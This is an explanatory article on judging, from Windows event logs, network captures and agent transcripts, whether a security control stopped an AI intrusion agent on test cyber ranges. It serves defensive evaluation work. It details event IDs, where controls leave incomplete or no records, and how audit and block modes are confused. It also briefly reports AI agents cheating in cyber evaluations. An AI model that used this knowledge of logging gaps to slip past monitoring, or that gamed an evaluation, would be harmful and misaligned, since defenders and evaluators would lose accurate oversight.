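# How to tell from logs and transcripts whether a security control stopped an AI intrusion agent

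## Why a failed attack does not show that a defence worked

An AI intrusion agent is a language model that operates hacking tools on its own to break into a computer network. Government institutes, security companies and AI developers run such agents against test networks to learn how capable the agents are and how well particular defences work. A count of failures is not enough to judge a defence, because an agent may fail for reasons unconnected with it. A security control is a measure meant to prevent a step of an attack, such as a firewall rule or a list of the only programs that a machine may run. To find out whether a control stopped the agent, evaluators compare the logs of the machines and the network with the record of what the agent did.

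Suppose an agent already controls one office computer and has found what looks like an administrator's password. It tries to log on to a second server, and its tool returns "access denied". A control may be responsible, such as a policy that forbids that account to log on over the network, or security software on the server that cut the session off. But the password may be wrong, or the account may have no rights on that server. The agent may have left the domain name out of the command. The tool may handle the server's version of the logon protocol badly and print "access denied" for every error, although Windows has separate error codes for a wrong password and a missing permission. The test network may also have a fault. For example, if the server's clock has drifted too far from the others, logons can fail for everyone, including legitimate administrators.

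The agent reads the same line in all of these cases. An evaluator who counts all such failures as successes for the defence will credit controls that did nothing, and a company may then rely on those controls. Evaluators may underrate an agent that only needed a working tool if they instead attribute its failure to the model.

### How an intrusion agent works

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent with a program, usually called a scaffold, that runs a loop. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the session history. The model replies with some written reasoning and a tool call, such as a Linux terminal command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the history and sends everything back to the model for the next command. This type of loop is usually called ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM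 Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model has a terminal and a Python interpreter.

A run is one session of the agent, from start to stop. The transcript records the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs of a run, as the agent saw them. An attack step is a stage the agent must complete to progress, such as obtaining a credential or logging on to a second machine. An attempt is one try at a step, usually a single tool call or a few in a row, and an agent may make dozens of attempts at the same step.

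Evaluators also limit how many tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) a run may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed 100 million per run on its test network The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens, and limits on turns or time can have the same effect. An agent may also lose information during a long run. In their main experiment, once the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. If an intrusion agent's summary omits a password, the agent loses it unless it also saved the password in a file.

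### Windows domains and cyber ranges

Many organisations manage their computers through a Windows domain, a group of machines and user accounts under one central directory, Microsoft's Active Directory. Servers called domain controllers hold the directory and check logons, so whoever controls one in effect controls the domain. A forest is one or more domains that share a directory structure and trust one another. Some organisations keep their most sensitive systems in a separate forest.

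Intruders usually start on an ordinary computer and move through others to reach the one they want, often using credentials (passwords, or the hashes and tickets that can stand in for them) collected on the way. This is called lateral movement. Because each step depends on the one before, one well-placed control can end an attack if there is no other route around it.

A cyber range is an isolated network of machines built for testing attacks and defences. One such range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the attack at 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Since the evaluators own every machine in a range, they can switch controls on and off, collect all the logs and return the network to a saved state. But the range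 also contains the mistakes they made when building it, and a misconfigured server can look just like a defended one to an agent.

### What the machines and the network record

Each Windows machine keeps structured event logs that record successful and failed logons, new services and, if the administrator has turned on the relevant setting, every program that started. Each entry has a time and often an account name and a reason code.

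Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each machine and monitors programs, files and network connections as they happen. It sends this data to a central console, raises alerts, and can block an action or cut the machine off from the network. A network capture is a copy of the traffic passing a point in the network. It shows which machine contacted which, when, and whether an answer came back, even when the content is encrypted.

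These records can narrow down the cause in the "access denied" case. If a complete capture at the second server contains no packet from the agent's machine, nothing on that server caused the failure. If the server's event log shows a failed logon at the time of the attempt, with the reason code for a bad password, the most likely cause is the credential.

### Detecting, blocking and containing

Defenders use "stopped" loosely for three different outcomes. Detecting an attack step means noticing and reporting it, though the step may still go ahead. Blocking the step means preventing it. Containing an intrusion means limiting what comes next, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account after the intruder has used it.

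A single EDR product can alert, block or contain, depending on its settings, so an attack step can succeed even though it triggered an alert. An evaluator would like to find a block record, which is a log entry showing that a control prevented the action. Containment can also make later actions fail. If an alert at 14:02 leads the software to isolate a machine at 14:05, a logon from that machine at 14:10 will fail however harmless it looks, because of the alert eight minutes earlier.

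Many controls can run in either block mode, which enforces their rules, or audit mode, which logs what they would have blocked but lets the action proceed. Administrators use audit mode to find out which legitimate programs a new rule would break before they enforce it. Audit entries can closely resemble block records, so a reader who overlooks the mode will credit the control with stopping an action that it let through.

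A control may have made a step fail even if the logs contain no block record, because some controls don't write one. For example, credential protection can put secrets out of reach, so that the agent's tool returns nothing and no log entry is made.

### Results from undefended and defended ranges

For much of 2026, the ranges behind AISI's published results had hardly any defences that could have made an attack fail. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described them as small, undefended enterprise networks that the agent can already access when it starts. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. In July, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting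 off alerts.

Failures were hard to interpret even there. An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed in April on Cooling Tower, a range centred on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. In the July tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI noted that the progress curves alone were not enough to tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

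AISI said in May that it would add active defences, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a hardened range it had spent five months building. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the range has stronger controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The network has three separate forests, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes some of its protections, including endpoint protection, a separate workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, single sign-on, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s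 hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

"Hardened" needs some qualification. The endpoint protection was automatic, and no security team, human or AI, responded to what it found, so the range tested blocking attacks far more than containing them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps credentials in an isolated part of memory, because the underlying technology worked badly with the range's nested virtual machines. So Credential Guard cannot explain an agent's failure to extract a credential in Zero Energy, even if the failure looks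 like one it would cause.

Faults in the range both helped and hindered the models. A router misconfiguration let them reach internal systems from the start, which AISI had not intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The next version will test separate starting points outside and inside the network. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one run of GPT-6 Astra, and AISI gives that model's score as 11 out of 11 completed runs. Excluding the twelfth run required a judgement about why it failed. Because the test environment caused the failure, the run is not evidence that the model was unable to complete the attack or that the defences worked.

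Two newer models reached the goal in the same range where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so the controls did not make the goal unreachable. They may still have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, or it may have planned badly and never tested them. The overall score is consistent with both explanations. The newer models' successes also don't show that the controls blocked nothing, since a 15-hour run leaves time for many blocked attempts before one succeeds.

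*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gave the model 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The same model then defeated AISI's hardened range in every completed run. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the targets differed and the router fault helped the model. They suggest that a failed attack on one set of defences predicts little about how an attack on another will go, unless someone has established which defence, if any, caused the failure. Irregular also scored the two models almost equally on evasion, at 52% and 51%, which is weak evidence, from a different test, that something other than skill at avoiding detection separated them in Zero Energy.

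Ranges with live defenders will make causes harder to trace, because the defences change during the run. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that assessments probably need such defenders now, but acknowledge that the tests will cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. Some researchers already use AI defenders. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, reports that they defended competently against frontier-class attackers.

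### Five verdicts and three questions

A verdict is the cause that an evaluator assigns to a failed attempt. There are five:

- A named control. One particular measure prevented the action, and the evaluator can say which.
- The agent. It chose a step that could not work, used the wrong password, wrote a malformed command or gave up.
- The tools. The command was sound, but the program that carried it out had a bug or did not suit the target.
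- The test environment. Something in the range or in the evaluators' own software was broken.
- Unresolved. The evidence fits more than one of the other causes.

A wrong-password error points to the agent if the agent misread the password in a file, but to a control if an automatic system had changed the password an hour earlier as a security measure. Evaluators need rules for cases like this, where the same error can have different causes. They also need the option to mark a failure "unresolved", since otherwise they tend to attribute doubtful failures to whichever cause they expected.

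A verdict covers what stopped a particular attempt, which may not be what ended the run. After a block, the agent may find another route, and the run may end hours later because the budget has run out or a machine has crashed. Success can also mislead, because an agent that reaches the goal by cheating has not necessarily beaten the controls. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

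A third question is what effect a control has on average, which requires comparing many runs with the control to many without it. Suppose a control blocks forty attempts over ten runs, but the agent still reaches its goal in every run. To learn whether the control made the agent slower or more expensive to operate, the evaluators have to run the agent again with the control switched off. A control with no block records could still have a larger effect than this one, if its presence led the agent to avoid the shortest route.

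## What each control leaves in the logs when it blocks something

To attribute a failed attempt to a control, evaluators first look for the record that the control leaves when it blocks something. Each type of Windows log entry has a number, called an event ID, and Windows spreads the entries over several logs. The Security log holds logons and firewall decisions, while products such as Microsoft Defender and AppLocker write to their own logs. Evaluators search by event ID because the logs are too large to read through. Each simulated attack campaign in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) produced 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records.

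The event IDs below belong to Microsoft's own controls. Other vendors' EDR products use different names for their records.

### What must be switched on before the run

If a log contains no block record, either nothing blocked the attempt or Windows was not recording that kind of event. Evaluators can tell the two apart only if they checked the logging settings beforehand. For the Security log, these settings are audit policies, each of which turns on logging of successes, failures or both for a group of events.

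| Event | Audit policy that must be on | Machine that writes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5157, blocked connection; 5156, permitted connection | Filtering Platform Connection | The one whose firewall made the decision |
| 5152, blocked packet | Filtering Platform Packet Drop | The one whose firewall made the decision |
| 4625, failed logon | Logon; Account Lockout | The one that received the logon attempt |
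| 4771, Kerberos pre-authentication failure | Kerberos Authentication Service | Domain controllers only |
| 4769, Kerberos service ticket request | Kerberos Service Ticket Operations | Domain controllers only |
| 4776, NTLM credential check | Credential Validation | A domain controller for domain accounts, the machine itself for local accounts |
| 4740, account lockout | User Account Management | A domain controller for domain accounts, the machine itself for local accounts |

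Microsoft warns that administrators may have to enable firewall auditing before any 5157 entries appear. Elastic, a company that makes log-search software, gives a one-line command that turns on connection auditing for both successes and failures. Successes are worth recording because a 5156 entry shows that the host firewall let a connection through. A policy that records only failures will also miss account lockouts, because Windows classes event 4740 as a success, marked by the "S" in the title of Microsoft's *4740(S): A user account was locked out*.

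The Defender, AppLocker and App Control logs do not depend on these audit policies, but the controls have to be running. AppLocker writes event 8001 when it has applied its policy and 8000 when it could not. App Control writes 3099 when it loads a policy. Microsoft's *WDAC debugging and troubleshooting* advises administrators to confirm which policies are active and enforced, and notes that Windows may also have built-in policies active. Defender writes event 5007 whenever its settings change, so if one appears halfway through a run, the defences at the end may differ from those at the start. The EDR sensor has its own log, and Microsoft's *View events in the Defender for Endpoint service event log* recommends checking it when, for example, a machine is missing from the central device list.

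Some of these entries may be missing from the collected logs. Windows logs have a size limit and normally overwrite their oldest entries. Packet-drop auditing writes an entry for each blocked packet, so it can fill the Security log and overwrite a logon failure before anyone has copied it. Central consoles may also lack entries that exist on the machines. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran an automated attacker against an eight-machine lab protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial EDR product. After each attack they copied the App Control, firewall and packet-drop events directly from the Windows machines, because the machines did not reliably forward them to Defender's central tables.

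Evaluators also need to clear anything left over from the previous run. In early trials by Prinos and Brush, alerts from earlier runs raised the machines' risk scores, so Defender isolated machines and contained accounts during later attacks. Several consecutive runs produced almost no results. The researchers could release isolated machines automatically but had to release contained accounts by hand in Defender's web portal.

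Evaluators can check the whole logging chain by deliberately triggering each control with a harmless action, such as starting an innocuous program that is not on the approved list, and then looking for the entry where they will search after the real run. If the test leaves no entry there, a missing entry after the real run won't show whether the control blocked anything.

### Block and audit records by control

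| Control | What it prevents | Block record | Audit-mode record | What the agent sees | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host firewall | Connections that its rules do not allow | 5157 (connection), 5152 (packet) | None; 5156 records a permitted connection | Usually a timeout | The machine is off, or no service is listening |
| Attack surface reduction rules | Particular risky actions, such as reading credentials from memory | 1121 | 1122 | "Access denied", or a program that never starts | The tool lacked administrator rights |
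| Defender Antivirus | Known or suspected malware | 1117, if the action was to block, quarantine or remove | None; 1116 alone records a detection | A virus warning, or a missing file | A failed download or a wrong file path |
| AppLocker | Programs and scripts that its rules do not allow | 8004 (programs), 8007 (scripts and installers) | 8003, 8006 | A message about policy, or a general error | A damaged file or missing file permissions |
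| App Control for Business, formerly WDAC | Programs, drivers and scripts that its policy does not allow | 3077 (programs and drivers), 8029 (scripts and installers) | 3076, 8028 | A message about policy, or a script that runs with reduced functions | An invalid signature or a missing component |
| Logon restrictions | Logons by certain accounts, from certain machines or at certain hours | 4625, 4771 or 4776 with a matching code | None | "Access denied" or "logon failure" | A wrong name or password |
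| Account lockout | Further guesses at a password | 4740, then refusals with a "locked" code | None | Logon failures, even with the right password | Another machine kept trying an old saved password |
| Machine isolation | Almost all traffic to and from a machine | An isolation action in the EDR console | None | Dead sessions and timeouts | A fault in the virtual network |
| Account containment | An account's access to other machines | Records whose names begin with ContainedUser | None | Refused access or dropped sessions | The account has no rights on the target |

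Whether the block or the audit entry has the lower event ID depends on the control. For attack surface reduction rules, Microsoft lists 1121 as the block and 1122 as the audit entry. For Defender's network protection, which stops connections to dangerous addresses, 1125 is the audit entry and 1126 is the block. AppLocker and App Control also give the lower number to the audit entry.

### Host firewall

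The Windows Filtering Platform is the part of Windows that enforces firewall rules. According to Microsoft's *5157(F): The Windows Filtering Platform has blocked a connection*, each entry records the program involved, the direction, the addresses and ports of both sides, the protocol, and the ID of the filter that blocked the connection. The evaluator can use a Windows command to export the full list of filters and look up that ID. They should export the list during the run, because Windows can assign new IDs after a restart. The filter may be the firewall's general default rather than the rule under test.

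For an inbound connection, Microsoft defines the source address as the local machine's and the destination address as that of the machine trying to connect. If an agent at 10.0.0.5 tries to reach a server at 10.0.0.20, the server's entry will, by this definition, list 10.0.0.5 as the destination. An evaluator who searches only the source field for the agent's address will miss the block. Searching both fields avoids this.

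A 5157 entry can also record a real block that has nothing to do with the agent. In a support article, Microsoft describes a server on which the firewall blocked a legitimate remote desktop service's outbound connection after one of Microsoft's hardening tools had been run. A hardened range may produce such entries all day. If a separate firewall between two subnets blocks traffic, the block appears only in that firewall's log, because the traffic never reaches the Windows machine behind it.

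### Program restrictions

AppLocker and App Control both restrict which programs may run. Microsoft's *Using Event Viewer with AppLocker* explains that an AppLocker entry lists the file's path, the rule, and the user or group the rule covers, which is usually enough to identify the rule that stopped a tool. AppLocker also writes event 8002 when it allows a program, so an 8002 entry for the agent's tool means AppLocker did not stop it from starting.

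App Control does not normally record the programs it allows, according to Microsoft. If there is no 3077 entry, App Control may have allowed the program, the agent may never have started it, or no policy may have been active. A Windows process auditing entry for the program would show that it did start.

Log entries for scripts are harder to interpret because the programs that run scripts, such as PowerShell, check them against the App Control policy and then determine how to enforce the result. Event 8029 nominally records a block, but PowerShell still runs the script in Constrained Language Mode, which switches off many of PowerShell's functions. An agent's script might run for several lines and then fail on an unavailable function. The control caused that failure, although the agent may conclude that the script has a bug. Server Core, the version of Windows Server without a desktop, doesn't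 have the log that would hold the 8029 entry.

App Control generates events 8028 and 8029, but they appear in the AppLocker log, so an evaluator who identifies the control by the log's name will credit the wrong one. Defender's central tables label events by their source instead. According to Microsoft's *Querying App Control events centrally using Advanced hunting*, an App Control block is named AppControlCodeIntegrityPolicyBlocked in these tables, and the name of the audit version ends in "Audited".

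Some entries resemble policy blocks but have another cause. Event 3033, which often indicates a revoked or expired signature, can occur on a machine with no App Control policy. If a policy is responsible, event 3077 should appear alongside event 3033. Ordinary Windows activity can also trigger related protections. In one example from Microsoft, Windows blocked PowerShell from loading one of Microsoft's own management components because the file lacked a Microsoft signature.

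### Attack surface reduction and antivirus

Attack surface reduction (ASR) rules are 19 rules in Microsoft Defender, each aimed at something attackers often do. Two are especially important for lateral movement. One blocks other programs from accessing the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that checks logons and keeps credentials in memory. The other stops programs from starting through PsExec and WMI, which both administrators and intruders use to run commands on remote machines.

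The LSASS rule leaves an incomplete record by design. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* explains that the rule suppresses reports about friendly programs and drops reports of duplicate blocks, so five blocked attempts may leave fewer than five entries. The rule also fires often on harmless software, since many programs request more access to LSASS than they need. A program may be blocked, then request less access and succeed, which leaves a genuine block record for an action that still went ahead with less access.

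According to the same reference, neither the LSASS rule nor the PsExec and WMI rule raises an EDR alert when it blocks something, so an evaluator who reads only the alert list will miss those blocks. Defender's central tables include ASR events, but Microsoft limits them to one entry per process per hour, so the count there can be too low.

Some blocks may leave no event even on the machine itself. In *Windows Defender* (Anonymous, 2022), a post on Microsoft's support forum, an administrator reported that several ASR rules seemed to work in tests but only some wrote an event. This is one report and may reflect a configuration mistake, but it is a reason to test every rule before the run.

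Defender Antivirus logs event 1116 when it detects malware and event 1117 when it acts on it. The actions Microsoft lists include "Block", "Quarantine" and "Remove" but also "Allow" and "No action", so an evaluator has to read the action field before treating a 1117 entry as a block record. Defender logs event 1118 or 1119 when it tries to act and fails.

Microsoft Defender may also quarantine a file after the program has run and returned its results. In that case, the agent loses the tool for later steps but hasn't failed at the current one. If the event log doesn't make the order clear, MPLog, one of Defender's support files, may help because it records the antivirus's actions in more detail.

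### Refused logons

Windows domains use two logon protocols, Kerberos and the older NTLM, which leave records in different places. With Kerberos, the agent's machine must first prove to a domain controller that it has the password, a stage called pre-authentication. The domain controller then issues a ticket, which the machine exchanges for a second ticket to the target server before contacting that server. A wrong password fails pre-authentication and leaves a 4771 entry on the domain controller, but no entry on the server, because the logon never reached it.

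With NTLM, the agent's machine contacts the server directly, and for a domain account the server passes the check to a domain controller. A failure normally leaves a 4776 entry on the domain controller and a 4625 entry on the server. Microsoft's *4776(S, F): The computer attempted to validate the credentials for an account* notes that the 4776 entry records the machine the logon came from but not the server it was for. If an agent tries one account on six servers in a minute, evaluators need the servers' own logs to tell the failures apart.

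Microsoft's *4625(F): An account failed to log on* and *4771(F): Kerberos pre-authentication failed* list codes for the reason an attempt failed. The short codes in the table are for Kerberos, and the long ones are for events 4625 and 4776. Microsoft lists a few of the long codes, such as those for a missing logon right and an authentication firewall, only for 4625.

| Code | Meaning | What it suggests |
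|---|---|---|
| 0xC0000064 | No such account name | A misspelled name, or an account that the defenders renamed |
| 0xC000006A; Kerberos 0x18 | Wrong password | An agent error, or a password that a control made unique or changed |
| 0xC000006D | General logon failure | Check the sub-status field for a more exact code |
| 0xC0000234 | Locked account | Account lockout; look for event 4740 |
| 0xC0000072 | Disabled account | A response by the defenders, or an account that was already disabled |
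| 0xC000006F, 0xC0000070 | Logon outside permitted hours, or from a machine the account may not use | A restriction on the account |
| 0xC000015B | The account has no right to log on in this way | A logon-rights policy on the target |
| 0xC0000413 | An authentication firewall protects the target | A restriction on accounts from another domain or forest |
| 0xC000005E, 0xC0000192 | No logon server available, or the Netlogon service is not running | A fault in the test environment |
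| Kerberos 0x12 | Revoked credentials | A locked, disabled or expired account |
| Kerberos 0x25 | Clocks too far apart | A fault in the test environment |
| Kerberos 0xE | Unsupported encryption type | A hardened setting, or a tool that asks for outdated encryption |

Event 4625 has a status field, which often contains the general code 0xC000006D, and a sub-status field, which gives the exact reason. Microsoft notes that the same general code can appear in a 4776 entry just because two machines have incompatible NTLM settings, in which case the password may be correct.

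The entry also gives a logon type. Type 3 is a logon over the network, for example to open a shared folder, and type 10 is a remote desktop session. Code 0xC000015B with type 3 means the account is not allowed to log on to that machine over the network. In the earlier example, this would confirm that a policy caused the "access denied" message, which was one of the possible explanations. If the server instead has a 4624 entry, which records a successful logon, the credential worked and the refusal came afterwards, most likely because the account lacked permission for what it tried to do.

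Code 0x25 in a 4771 entry means that the clocks on the agent's machine and the domain controller are too far apart. If only the target server's clock is wrong, the domain controller issues tickets normally and the server rejects them, so the evidence is in the server's reply to the agent's machine.

Windows does not log event 4771, which records a Kerberos pre-authentication failure, for accounts that do not require pre-authentication. Failed requests for a service ticket appear as event 4769. Microsoft says administrators will typically find many of these failures with code 0x20. That code only means that a ticket has expired, and it has little bearing on security.

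### Account lockout

Account lockout blocks logons to an account after a set number of wrong passwords. Windows records the lockout as event 4740. Later attempts fail with 0xC0000234 or Kerberos 0x12 even with the correct password, so the agent may discard a valid credential. If the account locked at 11:20 and the agent first tried the correct password at 11:24, this suggests the lockout stopped the agent, though the agent's own guessing may have triggered the lockout.

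Something other than the agent may have caused the lockout. The Caller Computer Name field in the 4740 entry identifies the computer that sent the logon request, not the computer the user was trying to reach. Petri's *Account Lockout Event ID 4740* calls this field the most misunderstood part of the record. The source is often a computer or phone with an old saved password, or a server that runs a service under the account. If the field identifies a range server that the agent never touched, the lockout is probably due to a fault in the range.

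### Isolated machines and contained accounts

EDR software can also contain an account, which stops that account from reaching other machines. The failures may come long after the action that caused them, as they may with an isolated machine. Evaluators therefore need the start and end times of each isolation or containment as well as the individual refusals.

Defender's containment records are more specific than most. In the data that Prinos and Brush collected, the records' names all began with ContainedUser, and they covered attempts to reach file shares, make remote procedure calls (requests for another machine to carry out a function) and open remote desktop sessions. Their times were exact to the second, and they were not throttled as ASR events are. Machine isolation is an action in the console, and an isolated Windows machine may not log each failed connection separately.

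A contained account can look like one that lacks permissions on the target, since in both cases the agent has a valid password and the target refuses access. An earlier success with the same account on the same target helps distinguish them. If access worked at 15:00, a containment record appears at 15:10, and access fails at 15:12, missing permissions probably don't explain the failure.

### Silent controls

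Some controls remove what an attacker needs, so Windows has no refusal to record. Common examples are Credential Guard, unique local administrator passwords and security updates.

Even an administrator cannot read the memory that Credential Guard isolates. A credential-extraction tool may therefore run normally and list the logged-on accounts without returning any usable secrets. The same result can occur if no valuable account was logged on, if the tool does not support that version of Windows, or if it ran without administrator rights.

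Indirect evidence can rule out some of these explanations. Before the run, evaluators can save the Windows report of whether Credential Guard is running. Logon records show whether an administrator had an open session at the time. Process and EDR records show whether the tool ran and with what rights. The Defender log shows whether antivirus or an ASR rule interfered. If the same tool extracted credentials from a similar machine without Credential Guard during the same run, the tool probably works. This evidence can make Credential Guard the most likely cause, but it does not directly record a block.

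AISI had to leave Credential Guard out of its lab. Prinos and Brush did too, because their virtual machines did not meet its hardware requirements.

LSA protection, a related feature, also guards the LSASS process. Microsoft says the ASR rule for LSASS adds no protection when LSA protection is on, and its portal then lists the rule as "not applicable". The logs on such a machine may therefore contain no 1121 entry even though the credentials were protected.

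Unique local administrator passwords prevent an intruder from using one machine's password to log on to others. Many networks once had the same local administrator password on every computer, but Windows can give each machine its own and change it regularly. When the agent tries the first machine's password on a second one, the logon fails with 0xC000006A, the code for any wrong password. Because the account is local, the 4625 and 4776 entries are both on the second machine, not the domain controller.

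Evaluators recognise the control by comparing the two machines. A successful logon to the first machine with the same password shows that the agent copied it correctly. The range's configuration then shows whether the passwords differ because of the control or because someone happened to set them differently when building the range. If the password worked on the first machine in the morning but fails there in the afternoon, a scheduled change is a likely reason, and the password system's records should contain the time of the change.

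Security updates block an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) by removing the flaw it relies on. An updated server usually responds to the exploit with an ordinary error or not at all, and it may log a malformed request or nothing. The list of installed updates shows whether the flaw was still present, and a network capture shows whether the exploit reached the server. Even if the update was installed, the exploit may have been faulty and might have failed against an older version too.

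A few updates write their own log entries. Microsoft's *KB5021131* describes an update after which a domain controller can log event 42 in the System log if an account lacks strong encryption keys. The entry is a sign of a weakness in the account's configuration and does not mean that anyone attacked it. Microsoft began another round of changes to Kerberos encryption with its January 2026 updates, so an evaluator who finds code 0xE needs to know which updates the domain controllers had at the time.

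### What a network capture adds

A network capture can show how far an attempt got, even when the Windows logs have no record of it. Most connections in a Windows network use TCP, which begins with a three-part exchange: the agent's machine sends an opening packet, the target answers that it is ready, and the agent's machine confirms. Failures at different points look different in the capture.

When a connection is refused, the target answers the opening packet with a reset, which ends the attempt at once. The agent's tool typically reports "connection refused". A reset usually means the machine is running but has no service on that port, although some network firewalls send resets on behalf of the machines they protect.

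When a connection is silently dropped, the opening packet gets no answer. The agent's machine resends it several times, at growing intervals, and eventually reports a timeout. Firewalls often drop connections this way, but a target machine that is switched off produces the same pattern.

When an application denies a request, the two machines connect and exchange data before the service returns an error such as "access denied". The firewall let the connection through, so the cause is more likely to be the credential, the account's permissions or a control within the service.

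When Windows Firewall is on, a timeout doesn't necessarily mean that a rule blocked the connection. Windows usually sends no reset for a port with no service behind it, a behaviour called stealth mode, so an attempt to reach a service that nobody installed also times out. Packet-drop records may help distinguish the two cases. A sample event 5152 entry published by Detection Wiki gives "Stealth" as the filter's origin, which would point to a missing service rather than a deliberate rule. Evaluators can also check whether the service was running, which is simpler and more reliable.

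Evaluators can distinguish a firewall drop from a machine that is down by checking a packet capture for replies to ARP requests. These are the broadcasts a machine uses to find a target's hardware address on the local subnet before sending it anything. A running Windows machine answers them even when its firewall blocks all other traffic from the sender. If the requests go unanswered, the target is probably off, disconnected or not at that address. This check does not work in many cloud networks, where the platform answers ARP requests itself. If the agent and the target are on different subnets, the capture has to come from the target's subnet, because the agent's machine looks up only the router's hardware address.

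If the target kept writing log entries and contacting the domain controller while the agent's packets went unanswered, it was running. An isolated machine usually keeps its connection to the EDR vendor's service while its other connections fail.

Capturing packets on both the agent's machine and the target narrows down where they disappear. If the opening packet leaves the agent's machine but never reaches the target, something in between dropped it, perhaps a network firewall or a faulty router. If it reaches the target and gets no answer, the cause is on the target, and a 5152 or 5157 entry in the target's logs may identify the filter.

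Encryption hides some of these differences. It leaves only the addresses, timing and amount of data visible, whereas signing, which protects traffic against changes, leaves the contents readable. SMB, the protocol Windows uses for shared folders, completes the logon before it starts encrypting, so a capture can show a refused logon while encryption hides a later refusal to open a folder. Even the readable refusal may not show why the logon failed, because the server sends the same failure code for a wrong username and a wrong password. The sub-status in the server's 4625 entry shows which was wrong.

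## What the agent's transcript shows and what it leaves out

Logs and network captures show activity on and between machines. They don't show that an agent stopped because it refused to continue or ran out of budget while planning its next move. Evaluators look for those causes in the transcript, which also contains the exact command behind each attempt. But much of a transcript is the agent's own explanations, and the agent sees too little of the network to be sure they are correct.

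### The parts of a transcript entry

Suppose an agent tries to open a shared folder on a file server, waits half a minute and gets no answer. The table lists the parts of the transcript entry for this attempt, starting with the strongest evidence of what happened.

| Part | In this example | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | A command to open the folder on 10.0.0.20 as the user "backup" | What the agent attempted |
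| Raw output | "Connection timed out" | What the tool reported |
| Exit code | 1 | Whether the tool ended normally or with an error |
| Timestamps | 14:10:02 and 14:10:32 | When the call started and how long it took |
| Commentary | "The firewall is blocking me" | What the agent concluded |
| Reasoning | A passage about which servers the account can probably reach | Why the agent may have chosen this step |

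Commentary is the text a model writes alongside its tool calls. Reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text many models write to work through a problem before they act.

The raw output here shows only that the tool waited and got no reply. The remark about the firewall is a hypothesis, since a server that is switched off would produce the same timeout. Repetition can make such a hypothesis look better supported than it is. In the scaffold that AISI used for a large transcript study in 2025, each new turn included the model's earlier commentary but not its earlier reasoning. With that design, the model can make a guess in turn 12 and repeat it as fact in turn 60. A search of the transcript for "firewall" may find a dozen mentions that are all based on one timeout.

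Raw output can be incomplete or misleading too, because the scaffold may truncate long output and the agent sometimes wrote the message itself. Several models in the AISI study built their own Python scripts. If a script prints "blocked by firewall" whenever a connection fails, that message is only the agent's guess, and the evaluator has to read the script in the tool call to notice this.

On Linux, an exit code of 0 means that a program finished without reporting an error. By convention, 127 means that the shell could not find the command, 126 that it found the file but could not run it, and 124 that a time-limiting utility stopped it. A program that crashes on a memory error usually gives 139. These codes describe the machine where the shell runs, which is often the agent's own, and a 127 there has no bearing on the target's defences. A 0 does not prove success either. When an agent pipes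 a tool's output into a text filter, the shell normally returns the filter's code instead of the tool's, and some tools return 0 after a refused logon because the program itself ran correctly.

The duration of a call is often more useful than its start time. A server that refuses a logon usually answers quickly, but a call that lasts exactly 30 seconds has probably hit a time limit in the tool or the scaffold.

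### What never reaches the transcript

A transcript covers only what passed between the scaffold and the model, so it contains no notice that an EDR product has isolated a machine. If the agent starts a program in the background, the program's later output appears only if the agent goes back to read it.

Transcripts have larger gaps when an agent delegates work to sub-agents, which are separate agents that it starts and instructs. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined an AI research agent's run of 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the work of sub-agents. The main agent's instructions show what it asked a sub-agent to do, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. In an intrusion run, the main transcript may hold only a sub-agent's one-line report that a server refused the logon. The command and the error message are in the sub-agent's own transcript, if the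 scaffold kept one. Pilditch and colleagues also note that some transcripts do not record tool failures, and recommend adding them to future logs.

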